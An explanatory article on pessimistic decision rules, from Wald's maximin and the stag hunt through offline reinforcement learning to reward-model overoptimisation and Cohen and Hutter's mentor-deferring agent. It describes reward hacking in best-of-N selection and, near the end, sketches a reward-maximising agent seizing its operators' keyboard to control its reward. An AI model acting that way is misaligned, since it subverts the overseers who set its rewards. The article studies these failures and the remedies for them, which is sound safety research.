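# Pessimism as a safety property and as a barrier to cooperation

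## What does it mean for an agent to assume the worst?

In decision theory, game theory and artificial intelligence, a pessimistic agent works out the worst expected outcome of each action or policy over a stated set of possibilities, then chooses the one whose worst expected outcome is least bad. The agent may be a person, a firm or a piece of software.

AI safety researchers deliberately build this rule into learning systems. A system that assumes the worst about untried actions will tend to avoid them, and some designs also hand such choices to a human mentor. But an agent that assumes the worst about a partner plans for betrayal, and two agents that both plan this way can miss a gain they both wanted. Whether an agent can stay cautious and still cooperate depends a good deal on the details of the rule, above all on which possibilities the agent considers when it looks for the worst one.

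### Policies, expected values and uncertainty sets

A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation it may face, either as a single action or as probabilities over several actions. Game theorists usually call this a strategy. The expected value of a policy is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. For example, a bet that pays 10 with 30% probability and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 3. An expected-value agent picks the policy with the highest expected value, so it needs a probability for everything that affects the payoff.

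An agent that assumes the worst takes the worst case over a set of possibilities, which later writers call an uncertainty set. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) built a general theory for a statistician who knows only that the truth lies somewhere in such a set. In one of its examples, a factory lot has an unknown proportion of defective units, and an inspector can test only a sample before accepting or rejecting the whole lot. In AI, the set may contain models of how the world works, candidate reward functions, or policies that a partner might follow.

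For cases in which probabilities over the class do not exist, or the experimenter does not know them, Wald thought it reasonable to choose the rule whose largest expected loss is smallest. He called this a minimax solution because he counted losses. With gains in place of losses the same rule reads

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{m \in U}\ V(\pi, m),$$

where $U$ is the uncertainty set, $m$ is one possibility in it, and $V(\pi, m)$ is the expected value of policy $\pi$ if $m$ is true. The formula works from the inside out. For each policy, find the possibility under which that policy does worst; then choose the policy whose worst result is highest.

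Wald described the problem as a game against Nature, in which Nature picks the truth and the experimenter picks the decision rule. "We can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the experimenter's risk, he wrote, but he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if she did, since her choice is unknown. He also showed that, under fairly weak conditions, the minimax solution is the one an expected-value agent would choose if it held the "least favorable" probabilities over the possible truths. So a pessimist acts like an expected-value agent with unusually pessimistic beliefs, which depend on the stakes and on which truths are considered possible, and need not match what the agent thinks likely.

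### A stag hunt

In Wald's book, the experimenter is uncertain about a world that has no goals. In the stag hunt, a standard example from game theory, the uncertainty is about what another agent will do. Two hunters each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to go after a stag or a hare. If both go after the stag, they catch it and get 5 each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the partner's.

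| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts stag | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Agent hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the agent's uncertainty set includes everything the partner could do, pessimism becomes maximin, the strategy that maximises a player's lowest possible payoff. The worst case for stag is 0 and the worst case for hare is 3, so the maximin choice is hare. Choosing at random does not help, because an agent that hunts stag with probability $q$ gets only $3(1-q)$ on average against a partner who hunts hare, which is below 3 unless $q$ is zero. The payoff that a maximin strategy guarantees is called the player's security level, which is 3 here.

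An expected-value agent estimates the probability $p$ that its partner will hunt stag. Stag is then worth $5p$ and hare is worth 3, so the agent hunts stag when $p$ is above 60%. At 90%, stag is worth 4.5, but a maximin agent still hunts hare. Even a thousand earlier hunts in which the partner chose stag would not change its decision, because the partner could still hunt hare this time.

### Why maximin is right in zero-sum games

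Maximin has a much stronger defence in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins a penny from the second if the sides match and pays the second a penny if they differ. If the first player always shows heads, an opponent who notices can win every round. The first player can break even on average against any opponent by showing heads or tails at random with equal probability. The opponent can also hold the first player to an average of zero by randomising in the same way.

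John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this agreement is general. His minimax theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which each player has finitely many actions and may randomise over them. In every such game

$$\max_{s_1}\ \min_{s_2}\ u(s_1, s_2) \;=\; \min_{s_2}\ \max_{s_1}\ u(s_1, s_2),$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two players' strategies and $u$ is the first player's expected payoff. The left side is the most that the first player can guarantee. The right side is the lowest ceiling that the second player can impose. Since the two are equal, a player who gives up the maximin strategy cannot hope for more against a competent opponent, and may well get less. Wald put the point in terms of spying: when both players use these strategies, neither can do better by finding out what the other is going to do. (Finiteness matters. In Wald's counterexample each player names a positive integer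 and the larger one wins. Neither player can guarantee anything better than a loss.)

Even here, following the rule can mean winning less. Against an opponent who shows heads every time, the randomising player still only breaks even on average, while a player who noticed the pattern would win a penny a round. But the opponent in a zero-sum game has every reason to stop doing this, and a good opponent tries to bring about the other player's worst case.

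That last reason does not apply in a general-sum game, where both players can gain or both can lose. The equation still holds in a different form. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) explain in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that each player's security level is the value of an imaginary zero-sum game against an adversary whose payoffs are the player's own with the sign reversed. The real opponent in matching pennies has those payoffs, but the real partner in the stag hunt does not. A partner who expects the agent to hunt stag earns 5 by joining in and 3 by staying away, so leaving the agent empty-handed would mean giving up 2.

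The maximin agent ignores this, because maximin uses only the agent's own payoffs. If the partner's reward for a shared stag rises from 5 to 100 and its reward for a hare falls to zero, the agent still takes the hare. Hargreaves Heap and Seven list among the rule's attractions that it needs little information. That is an advantage when the agent knows nothing about its partner's interests, but an agent that does know them and still uses maximin is ignoring its best evidence about what the partner will do.

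Still, a worst case can come about without malice. The partner may hunt hare by mistake or because it doubts the agent. The stag hunt has two Nash equilibria in which neither hunter randomises and each hunter's choice is the best reply to the other's. Either both hunt stag or both hunt hare. Every Nash equilibrium gives each player at least the security level, but an agent that hunts stag in hope of the better equilibrium gets 0 if its partner hunts hare. Maximin can therefore be reasonable in some general-sum games, even without the zero-sum justification. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct some in which two maximin players do better than two equilibrium players.

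### Between one belief and every possibility

The expected-value hunter commits to a single probability, while the maximin hunter ignores probabilities altogether. Most real ignorance lies between these extremes, and Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) gave the standard form of the rule for these intermediate cases in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*.

Daniel Ellsberg proposed a thought experiment with two urns. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B holds 100 balls, red or black, in unknown proportion. A bet on either colour from either urn pays 100 dollars if it wins. Many people are indifferent between the colours but would rather bet on urn A than on urn B, and no single probability of drawing black from urn B can explain this. Preferring A when betting on black implies that black has less than a 50% chance in urn B, and preferring A when betting on red implies the same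 of red, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

A set of probabilities explains this. Suppose a person thinks that urn B may hold anything from 40 to 60 black balls, and values each bet by its lowest expected payoff over that range. A bet on either color is then worth 40 dollars with urn B and 50 dollars with urn A. Under this rule, called maxmin expected utility, an agent ranks each option by its minimum expected utility over a set of probability distributions and chooses the highest.

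Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent's preferences fit this description exactly when they satisfy five conditions. Three are routine (the agent can rank all its options consistently, for instance). The fourth, certainty-independence, requires that mixing two options with the same sure thing never reverses their order. The fifth, uncertainty aversion, requires that an agent indifferent between two options like a mixture of them at least as well as either. Urn B shows why a pessimist would, since tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to back gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn holds. Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved that, unless the agent is indifferent among all its options, its preferences determine the set uniquely, so its degree of pessimism can in principle be inferred from its choices. Both results are the same in the version they published in 1989.

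Suppose an agent in the stag hunt estimates a 90% chance that its partner will hunt stag but allows for an error of 20 percentage points. Its uncertainty set runs from 70% to 100%. The worst-case payoff for stag is $5 \times 0.7 = 3.5$, which beats the hare, so this pessimist hunts stag. With an allowance of 30 points, the lowest probability is 60% and the two options tie. With 40 points, stag is worth 2.5 at worst and the agent goes for the hare. All three agents have the same best estimate and follow the same rule, so their choices differ only because of the size of their uncertainty sets.

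The two earlier hunters are at the ends of this scale. A set with one member gives the expected-value agent, and a set with every probability from 0 to 100% gives maximin. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) treats maximin, which judges an action by its worst outcome regardless of that outcome's probability, as extreme ambiguity aversion within Gilboa and Schmeidler's model. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024), which uses the engineers' term "ambiguity set", also describes a softer rule that gives distributions different penalties rather than simply including or excluding them, so that a far-fetched one counts for less than a credible one.

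### Three attitudes that resemble pessimism

Risk aversion is a dislike of gambles even when the odds are known. Suppose the stag hunt payoffs are kilograms of meat, and a hunter's satisfaction grows with the square root of the meat. That hunter needs a probability of about 77% before going after the stag, while the expected-value agent needed 60%. If the chance is known to be exactly 70%, the risk-averse hunter declines and the pessimist accepts, because the pessimist assumes the worst only about unknown probabilities. Conversely, risk aversion cannot explain a preference for urn A, because every bet on Ellsberg's urns has the same prize.

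Minimax regret compares each result with the best the agent could have had. An agent forgoes 2 if it hunts hare while its partner hunts stag, and 3 if it hunts stag alone. If it must choose one or the other and wants to minimise its largest regret, it picks hare, as a maximin agent does. If the stag's payoff rises to 7, an agent that hunts hare can forgo 4, so the regret-minimiser switches to stag while the maximin agent stays with hare. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that their theorem applies to Wald's criterion and not to the regret criterion, which they credit to the statistician Leonard Savage.

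An agent may also want to beat the other player. Hargreaves Heap and Seven treat this as a change in what the agent wants, because it replaces each player's payoff with the difference between the two players' payoffs, which always makes the game zero-sum. In the stag hunt, a shared stag is then worth 0 to the agent, while hunting hare against a partner who hunts stag is worth 3. The rivalrous agent hunts hare even when it is certain that its partner will hunt stag, whereas a pessimist with that certainty would hunt stag too. The two can be hard to tell apart until they are assured that their partner will hunt stag.

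### Four questions to ask of a pessimistic agent

The word "pessimistic" covers agents that behave very differently, and the answers to four questions account for most of the difference.

1. What is the worst case taken over? An agent can be pessimistic about the physics of a bridge and hold an ordinary estimate of its partner's intentions, or the reverse. The distinction matters because partners respond to incentives and bridges do not. In the textbook chapter *Multiagent Systems*, nature is a special agent with no preferences, and the advice is that a strategic agent should not treat other strategic agents as part of it.

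2. How large is the set? In the stag hunt, an allowance of 20 points around an estimate of 90% leaves cooperation intact and one of 40 points ends it. A designer who reports that a system "plans for the worst case" has said little until this number is known.

3. What is the fallback? This is what the agent does when every option looks bad in the worst case: it may defer to a mentor, abstain, or defend itself. A fallback that is safe for the agent may not be harmless to others. The hunter who retreats to the hare keeps 3 and leaves a partner who went for the stag with nothing.

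4. Does evidence shrink the set? An agent that has seen its partner hunt stag in 90 of 100 comparable hunts can, by the usual statistical formula, cut its allowance to about 6 points, and its worst case for the stag rises to 4.2. If the set contains everything the partner could conceivably do, no record of good behaviour will make it smaller.

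## Why does pessimism help an agent that learns from fixed data?

The simplest case for pessimism involves an agent acting alone. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent chooses a policy from a record of past actions and their results, and can't try anything new before the policy goes into use. The data are typically hospital records or logs of human driving, since experiments on patients or in traffic are costly and risky. The uncertainty set here contains every reward level that fits the record, so it is wide for actions that appear rarely and narrow for actions that appear often.

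### Two actions, one with a single trial

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. The data contain 1,000 trials of action A, with an average reward of 0.6, and one trial of action B, with a reward of 1. A greedy agent picks the action with the highest average reward, however few trials that average is based on, so it picks B.

One reward of 1 is weak evidence. B might pay 1 every time, or it might pay 1 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, puts a number on the doubt. With at least 95% probability, the average of $n$ independent rewards between 0 and 1 lies within

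$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

of the true mean. That margin is about 0.04 for A and 1.36 for B. An action's average minus its margin is its lower confidence bound, which comes to 0.56 for A and −0.36 for B, so an agent that picks the highest lower confidence bound picks A. B's bound is below the lowest possible reward, so at this level of confidence a single trial rules out nothing. Ten trials of B, all paying 1, would lift its bound to 0.57, and the pessimist would switch.

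Greedy choice goes wrong systematically here because averages based on few trials vary the most, so the highest average among many actions often belongs to a rarely tried action whose few results happened to be high. If 100 actions are all worth 0 and each has one noisy trial (with a standard deviation of 1), the highest result will be about 2.5 on average. The greedy agent picks that action expecting about 2.5, but the action is worth 0. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation because the errors in the data also determine which action the agent picks. If the action were fixed in advance, the errors would average out to zero.

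A larger record does not always protect a greedy agent. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, prove that for any record of 500 or more trials there is a problem in which the best action supplies over 90% of the data and the greedy agent still loses almost 0.3 on average. The loss comes from rarely tried actions, any of which may happen to yield a reward of 1 on its only trial.

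An agent that could act while learning would soon try B again, see lower rewards and revise its estimate. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) describe the loss of this correction as the central difficulty of offline learning. In a sequence of decisions the error also spreads, because the value of an action includes the estimated value of the state it leads to. One overestimate late in the sequence makes every earlier action that leads there look better than it is. A mentor could supply the missing information safely, but an agent with only the record has to choose without it.

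### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang extended the lower confidence bound to sequences of decisions. An episode has $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts from the last step and works backwards. At each step $h$ it does the following:

1. For every state and action, estimate from the data the immediate reward plus the value of the state that comes next.
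2. Compute a margin $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, which is larger where the data are thinner. With high probability, the margins must cover the estimation error at every state, action and step at once.
3. Subtract the margin from the estimate, and cut the result off at zero and at the most that the remaining steps could pay.
4. In each state, select the action with the highest remaining value, and store that value for use at step $h-1$.

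Caution accumulates because the stored values are already pessimistic. Even an action tried a thousand times loses value if it leads to a state the data barely covers. Pessimistic algorithms subtract a margin for uncertainty, whereas algorithms for agents that can explore often add a similar margin as a bonus, to draw the agent towards what it has not tried.

If the margins hold, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ loses at most this much compared with the optimal policy $\pi^*$:

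$$V^{\pi^*}(s_1) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_1)\ \le\ 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Gamma_1(s^*_1,a^*_1)+\dots+\Gamma_H(s^*_H,a^*_H)\big].$$

Here $s^*_h$ and $a^*_h$ are the state and action at step $h$ on the path that the optimal policy would take. The bound does not depend on how much data there is anywhere else. A driving log that covers good driving well need not include any driving on the pavement. The learned policy can outperform the drivers who produced the log, since their bad habits do no harm if the good actions appear often enough. However, the data must come from the same environment in which the agent will act.

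The proof turns on how far the algorithm underestimates at each step. Let $\iota_h(s,a)$ be the true expected reward plus the stored value of the next state, minus the pessimistic estimate. Jin and colleagues show that the loss is at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_h \iota_h\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_h \iota_h\Big].$$

For a greedy agent, the main danger is the sum along the learned policy's own path. The agent chose that path because the estimates there were high, so $\iota_h$ tends to be negative there, and subtracting these negative values increases the loss. Once the algorithm subtracts the margins, $\iota_h$ lies between 0 and $2\Gamma_h$, so the sum along the learned path can only reduce the loss. Dropping that sum from the bound leaves the sum along the optimal path, which is at most twice the sum of the margins along that path.

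For a single choice the whole argument fits on one line, which Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, regard as folklore:

$$\mu_{a^*}-\mu_{\hat a}\ \le\ \mu_{a^*}-(\hat\mu_{\hat a}-b_{\hat a})\ \le\ \mu_{a^*}-(\hat\mu_{a^*}-b_{a^*})\ \le\ 2b_{a^*}.$$

Here $\mu$ is an action's true mean, $\hat\mu$ is its average in the record and $b$ is its margin, while $a^*$ is the best action and $\hat a$ is the agent's choice. The middle inequality holds because the agent chose the action with the highest lower confidence bound. The guarantee is useful only if the record covers the best action. In the example, the bound on the loss is 0.09 if A is the best action, but 2.7 if B is, which is useless because no loss can exceed 1.

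No other method can avoid this dependence on uncertainty along the optimal path. For any algorithm, Jin and colleagues construct a problem and a dataset on which the loss averages at least a fixed multiple of that uncertainty. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the upper and lower bounds on the loss match, apart from factors that grow with the number of features and steps.

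### How much must the record cover?

Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage with one number, $C^*$, the smallest constant for which

$$\frac{d^{*}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\le C^*\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

The numerator is how often the optimal policy visits a given state and takes a given action there, and the denominator is that pair's share of the data. If all the data come from the optimal policy, $C^*=1$. For a single choice, $C^*$ is one divided by the best action's share, so it is 2 if the best action makes up half the data and 100 if it makes up 1%. Much of the earlier theory required the data to cover every policy, good or bad.

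With $N$ trials, the lower-confidence-bound rule loses at most about $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, ignoring logarithms. Going from a 50% share to a 1% share therefore takes 50 times as much data for the same guarantee. (Their margin also grows with the number of actions, so that all the bounds can hold together. It gives 0.05 for A and 1.48 for B, and A still wins.)

For a single choice, no rule does much better than the pessimistic one when $C^*$ is at least 2. Below 2, the best action makes up more than half the record, so an agent can copy the most frequent action. Its expected loss then falls exponentially with the size of the record, far faster than under the pessimistic rule. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no setting of the margin makes the pessimistic rule optimal in both cases. When the agent faces two or more different situations and chooses an action in each, however, the pessimistic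 rule is close to optimal over the whole range of $C^*$.

### Pessimism without counting

Counting trials works when there are few states. A robot with a camera hardly ever sees the same image twice, so its designers train a neural network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Trustworthy margins for a network are hard to compute. Conservative Q-Learning, the method of Kumar and colleagues, does without them. It adds a penalty to the network's ordinary training error:

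$$\alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal D}\,Q(s,a)\Big].$$

The logarithm is a smooth approximation of the highest estimate in a state, and the last term is the average estimate for the actions that the dataset $\mathcal D$ contains there. If the network gives its highest value to an action missing from the data, the gap between the two terms is large, and training lowers that value and raises the values of the recorded actions. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly it does this. Kumar and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is large enough and the policy changes slowly during training, the network does not overestimate the policy's value, though it may still overestimate single actions. They chose this weaker guarantee because a lower bound on every action would make the method more cautious than it needs to be.

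In Kumar and colleagues' 2020 tests, the benefit of pessimism depended heavily on the data. On simulated robots with data from a single policy, their method roughly matched the best earlier ones. On a mixture of random and expert data for a one-legged hopping robot, it scored 110.5, against 11.1 for the best earlier method, on a scale where an expert gets about 100. But *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that in similar mixtures for two other robots, the method's performance fell as the share of random data rose. A theorem by Kumar and colleagues suggests that this happens because the penalty in effect discourages departures from the policy that produced the data, and staying close to a random policy hurts performance. These results are for a single agent learning alone, and using the penalty to train teams raises other problems.

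### Is pessimism the best rule?

Jin and colleagues describe pessimism as minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a much better worst case. Xiao and colleagues replied that for fixed data this is a weak recommendation. They studied rules that pick the action with the highest

$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of trials of action $i$. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in Conservative Q-Learning.) A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it greedy, and a positive value makes it optimistic, so that it favours actions with few trials. For any $\alpha$ in a suitable range, the worst-case loss is within a logarithmic factor of the best achievable.

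In the two-action example, greedy and optimistic agents take B and lose 0.6 if B is worthless. The pessimist takes A and loses 0.4 if B pays 1 every time. The rules' bad cases are about equally bad, since they all come from the action with the fewest trials. Comparing the rules problem by problem doesn't produce a winner either. Xiao and colleagues prove that any algorithm must, on some problem, do arbitrarily worse than another minimax-optimal algorithm.

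Pessimism has the advantage because the conditions it needs are more likely to hold than those optimism needs. Suppose there are ten actions, and a random five have plenty of data while the others have one trial each. The pessimist does well if the five well-tried actions include a good one, while the optimist needs them to include all the bad ones, which is much less likely. Xiao and colleagues compared the guarantees for the two rules and found that the pessimist's was better with probability at least $1-1/\binom{k}{m}$, where $k$ is the number of actions and $m$ is the number with plenty of data. That is over 99% in this example, but only 50% with two actions. In their simulations, the share of problems on which pessimism did better also approached 100% as the number of actions grew.

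They also offer a criterion under which pessimism does better than the greedy and optimistic rules. It divides each rule's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value if that action were already known. The pessimist's ratio never exceeds a slowly growing logarithmic factor, while the ratios of the other two rules can outgrow that factor without limit. Pessimism therefore suits a designer who wants small losses whenever the record is informative about a good course of action, and who accepts missed opportunities when it is not. Jin and colleagues' optimality result uses a similar weighting, measuring loss against the uncertainty along the optimal path, and the two papers are compatible.

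Another objection to pessimism is based on average loss rather than the worst case. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) assumes that the designer has prior probabilities for the rewards and wants to minimize the average loss under them. The best policy is then greedy, meaning that it takes the action with the highest expected reward given the data in each situation. No pessimistic policy can do better on average.

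This is correct, but the choice depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the rewards in the example are all 0 or 1, and the designer at first treats every success rate as equally likely. After one success, B's expected reward is 2/3, against 0.6 for A, so the designer takes B. Another designer starts with a prior that untried actions succeed a quarter of the time on average, and gives it the weight of four earlier trials. B's expected reward is then 0.4, so this designer takes A. With only one trial of B, the choice rests almost entirely on beliefs that did not come from the data. Pessimism is for designers who have no prior they trust enough to decide by, much as Wald recommended it for experimenters without one.

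### Over-optimised reward models

Language-model developers meet the same problem when they use a reward model, a network that scores responses and usually learns to do so from human judgements. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a system generates $N$ responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. The scores are most reliable for typical responses. As $N$ grows, the sample includes more untypical responses, and the reward model scores some of them too highly. Past a certain $N$, the score of the returned response keeps rising while its quality falls. This is a form of reward hacking, and the overrated response that the system returns corresponds to action B.

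An early remedy was to train an ensemble of several reward models and discount a response on which they disagree or, in the most pessimistic version, use the lowest score. Two papers from 2023 give the result in their titles: *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste and colleagues, and *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*, by Eisenstein and colleagues. An ensemble does not protect against a mistake that all its members share, because their scores then agree.

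More recent work applies pessimism at the moment of choosing a response. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues worked out why best-of-N first improves and then declines. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its loss is at most

$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's typical error on ordinary responses and $C$ measures how rarely the language model produces the good ones. Drawing more responses makes a good one likelier to turn up, which shrinks $C/N$. It also gives the reward model more chances to be badly wrong, and on some problems the loss really does grow with $\sqrt N$. The best $N$ depends on quantities that developers usually do not know and that vary from prompt to prompt.

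Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, draws $N$ responses and gives each response with score $r$ the weight $\max(0,(r-\lambda)/\beta)$, choosing the threshold $\lambda$ so that the weights of those $N$ responses average 1. It then draws fresh responses, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no response can become more than about $1/\beta$ times as likely as it was under the original model. A rare response with an undeserved top score therefore stays rare however many responses the system draws, whereas best-of-N returns it every time it turns up.

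With the right $\beta$, the loss is proportional to $\varepsilon$, which is the best any method can guarantee in this setting. Best-of-N can guarantee only a loss proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. For an error of 0.01, these losses are 0.01 and about 0.05, again without constants. Achieving the smaller loss takes more computation (roughly 100 responses instead of 22), and developers have to tune $\beta$. In tests by Huang and colleagues on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-N rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while accuracy under their method did not fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a simpler method, HedgeTune, which searches for the settings at which selection stops helping. It clearly outperformed standard best-of-N with little extra computation.

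Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider Huang and colleagues' method too conservative because it holds back all unusual responses alike, including good ones. They instead give each response its own penalty. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When the prediction error is large, the response is probably atypical, so the system subtracts a multiple of that error from the response's score. They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter language model, training the penalty only on GSM8K problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the system chose among 512 responses.

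| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The gain on GSM8K is 9.6 percentage points. (The paper's larger figure of 15.5% compares the method's best result at any $N$ with the reward model's result at $N = 512$.) But a developer who knew the best $N$ for the reward model alone would have reached 79.3%, against 82.6% for the penalised version at its own best $N$. About two thirds of the gain therefore comes from protecting against a bad choice of $N$. The penalty's weight also matters. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, a weight of 0.2 barely helped, at 72.5%, while 0.8 gave 81.0%. The penalty adds modest overhead, since scoring it takes about as much computation as scoring the reward and can run in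 parallel.

On the two harder tests, the system did best when it picked the most typical-looking response without using the reward model. In one GSM8K example, the penalty moved a long wrong answer from first place among 1,000 responses to 996th. In another, it moved a short correct answer in the required format from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues attribute both changes largely to format, since only the correct answer followed the pattern of the training responses. A correct answer in an unfamiliar form would also lose points, and a system with only fixed data could not discover the mistake unless someone who can judge the answer stepped in.

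## How does pessimism make an agent defer to a mentor, and what has been proved?

An agent that learns while it acts can make irreversible mistakes. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a minimal example with two environments. In the first, the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes action *a*, but if it ever takes action *b*, its reward is 0 forever after. In the second, the two actions swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in cannot find out safely, so any rule it follows does badly in at least one of them. Pessimism alone doesn't help here, because both actions have the same worst case.

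Someone who already knows which action is safe can help the agent, so researchers give it a mentor, a human or trusted policy that can choose the action in its place. The researchers then have to decide when the agent should hand over control.

### Cohen and Hutter's agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, base the decision on a worst-case estimate. After each action their agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It has a countable collection of world-models, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. The agent starts with a prior weight on every model and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predict well gain weight. It does the same for a collection of mentor-models, which are guesses about the mentor's policy. At each step it then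 does the following:

1. Rank the world-models by weight and take them from the top until their total weight exceeds a fraction β. These models form the uncertainty set.
2. Select the policy with the best worst case over this set. Its worst-case value is the pessimistic value, $Y$.
3. Draw one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their weights, and calculate the value $X$ of following that mentor-model in that world.
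4. Defer to the mentor if $X$ exceeds $Y$ by more than a random positive amount $Z$, or if $Y$ is zero. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 2.

Suppose four world-models have weights of 60%, 25%, 11% and 4%. The set contains the top two when β is 0.8 and the top three when β is 0.95, so a higher β makes the agent more pessimistic. Values run from 0 to 1, and later rewards count for less. Suppose also that $Z$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If the draw gives $X = 0.7$ while $Y = 0.3$, the agent defers with a probability of 20%. If $Y$ has risen to 0.65, the probability with the same draw is only 2.5%.

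### Matching the mentor while asking less

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy is at least as high as the mentor's in the limit, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. Both results assume that the agent's models include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some small positive amount.

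The proof uses a lemma about the uncertainty set. A model whose predictions keep differing from the truth loses weight, so all the models left in the set eventually predict almost exactly what happens under the agent's policy. Pessimism then does little harm, because even the worst model in the set is nearly correct. The models also learn to predict what happens under the mentor's policy, as long as the mentor keeps acting. If the mentor could go on earning noticeably more than the agent, the agent would keep deferring, see the mentor's results, and eventually be able to expect those results even under the worst model in the set.

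These results hold in the limit and don't show how long the agent takes to get there. The agent may also keep asking questions forever, even though the probability that it asks falls to zero. If it defers at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, for example, the expected number of questions grows without bound, though very slowly.

Cohen and Hutter point out that the only known guarantee stronger than matching the mentor in environments this general is asymptotic optimality, meaning that the agent eventually does as well as possible, and that it rules out safe behaviour. An agent can be sure of finding the best policy in every environment only if it eventually tries everything, including the actions that destroy it.

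### The model in which reward stops for ever

The models in the set may disagree for ever about actions that nobody has taken, and the safety theorem depends on this disagreement. In the theorem, an event is a set of histories that end in an action, such as all those in which someone has just switched off a power station. Take any event $E$ that has not happened yet. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

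the agent never, in its whole lifetime, takes the action that makes $E$ happen for the first time. Here $\mu$ is the true environment, $w(\mu)$ is its prior weight, and $c_E$ is a positive constant that depends on the event. The mentor may still cause $E$. The designers do not have to describe $E$ or even think of it. They need only a limit on how much computation it takes to recognise $E$, so that the agent's collection includes models that can detect it.

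The proof uses one such model, $\mu_E$, which behaves exactly like the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives zero reward from then on. Before $E$ happens, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at its starting value, $c_E$. The weight of the true environment may fall by chance, but the probability that it ever drops to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%. The weight of $\mu_E$ therefore probably stays above $1-\beta$. The models outside the uncertainty set have a combined weight of less than $1-\beta$, so $\mu_E$ must be inside the set.

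When $\mu_E$ is in the set, any policy whose next action causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers a policy with a positive worst-case value if there is one, and defers to the mentor if there is none. In both cases, the agent does not cause $E$ itself.

Since $c_E$ is the ratio of the two prior weights, $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$. If that weight is one in a thousand, a β of 0.999 guarantees nothing, while a β of 0.99999 gives 99% safety. If it is one in a million, 99% safety requires a β of 0.99999999. When $E$ is more complicated, $\mu_E$ has less prior weight, so the guarantee requires more pessimism. A long initial period under the mentor's control would help, because the true environment and $\mu_E$ both gain weight as the agent watches.

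Cohen and Hutter also sketch an informal case that needs much less pessimism. Suppose operators reward an agent by typing a score on a keyboard. In one model, reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and in another, it depends on which keys are pressed. Both models fit the past equally well. An ordinary reward-maximiser might find it worthwhile to seize the keyboard and learn which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set evaluates the seizure using the first, in which reward would be low because the operators would be very dissatisfied, so it leaves the keyboard alone.

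### What the safety theorem leaves open

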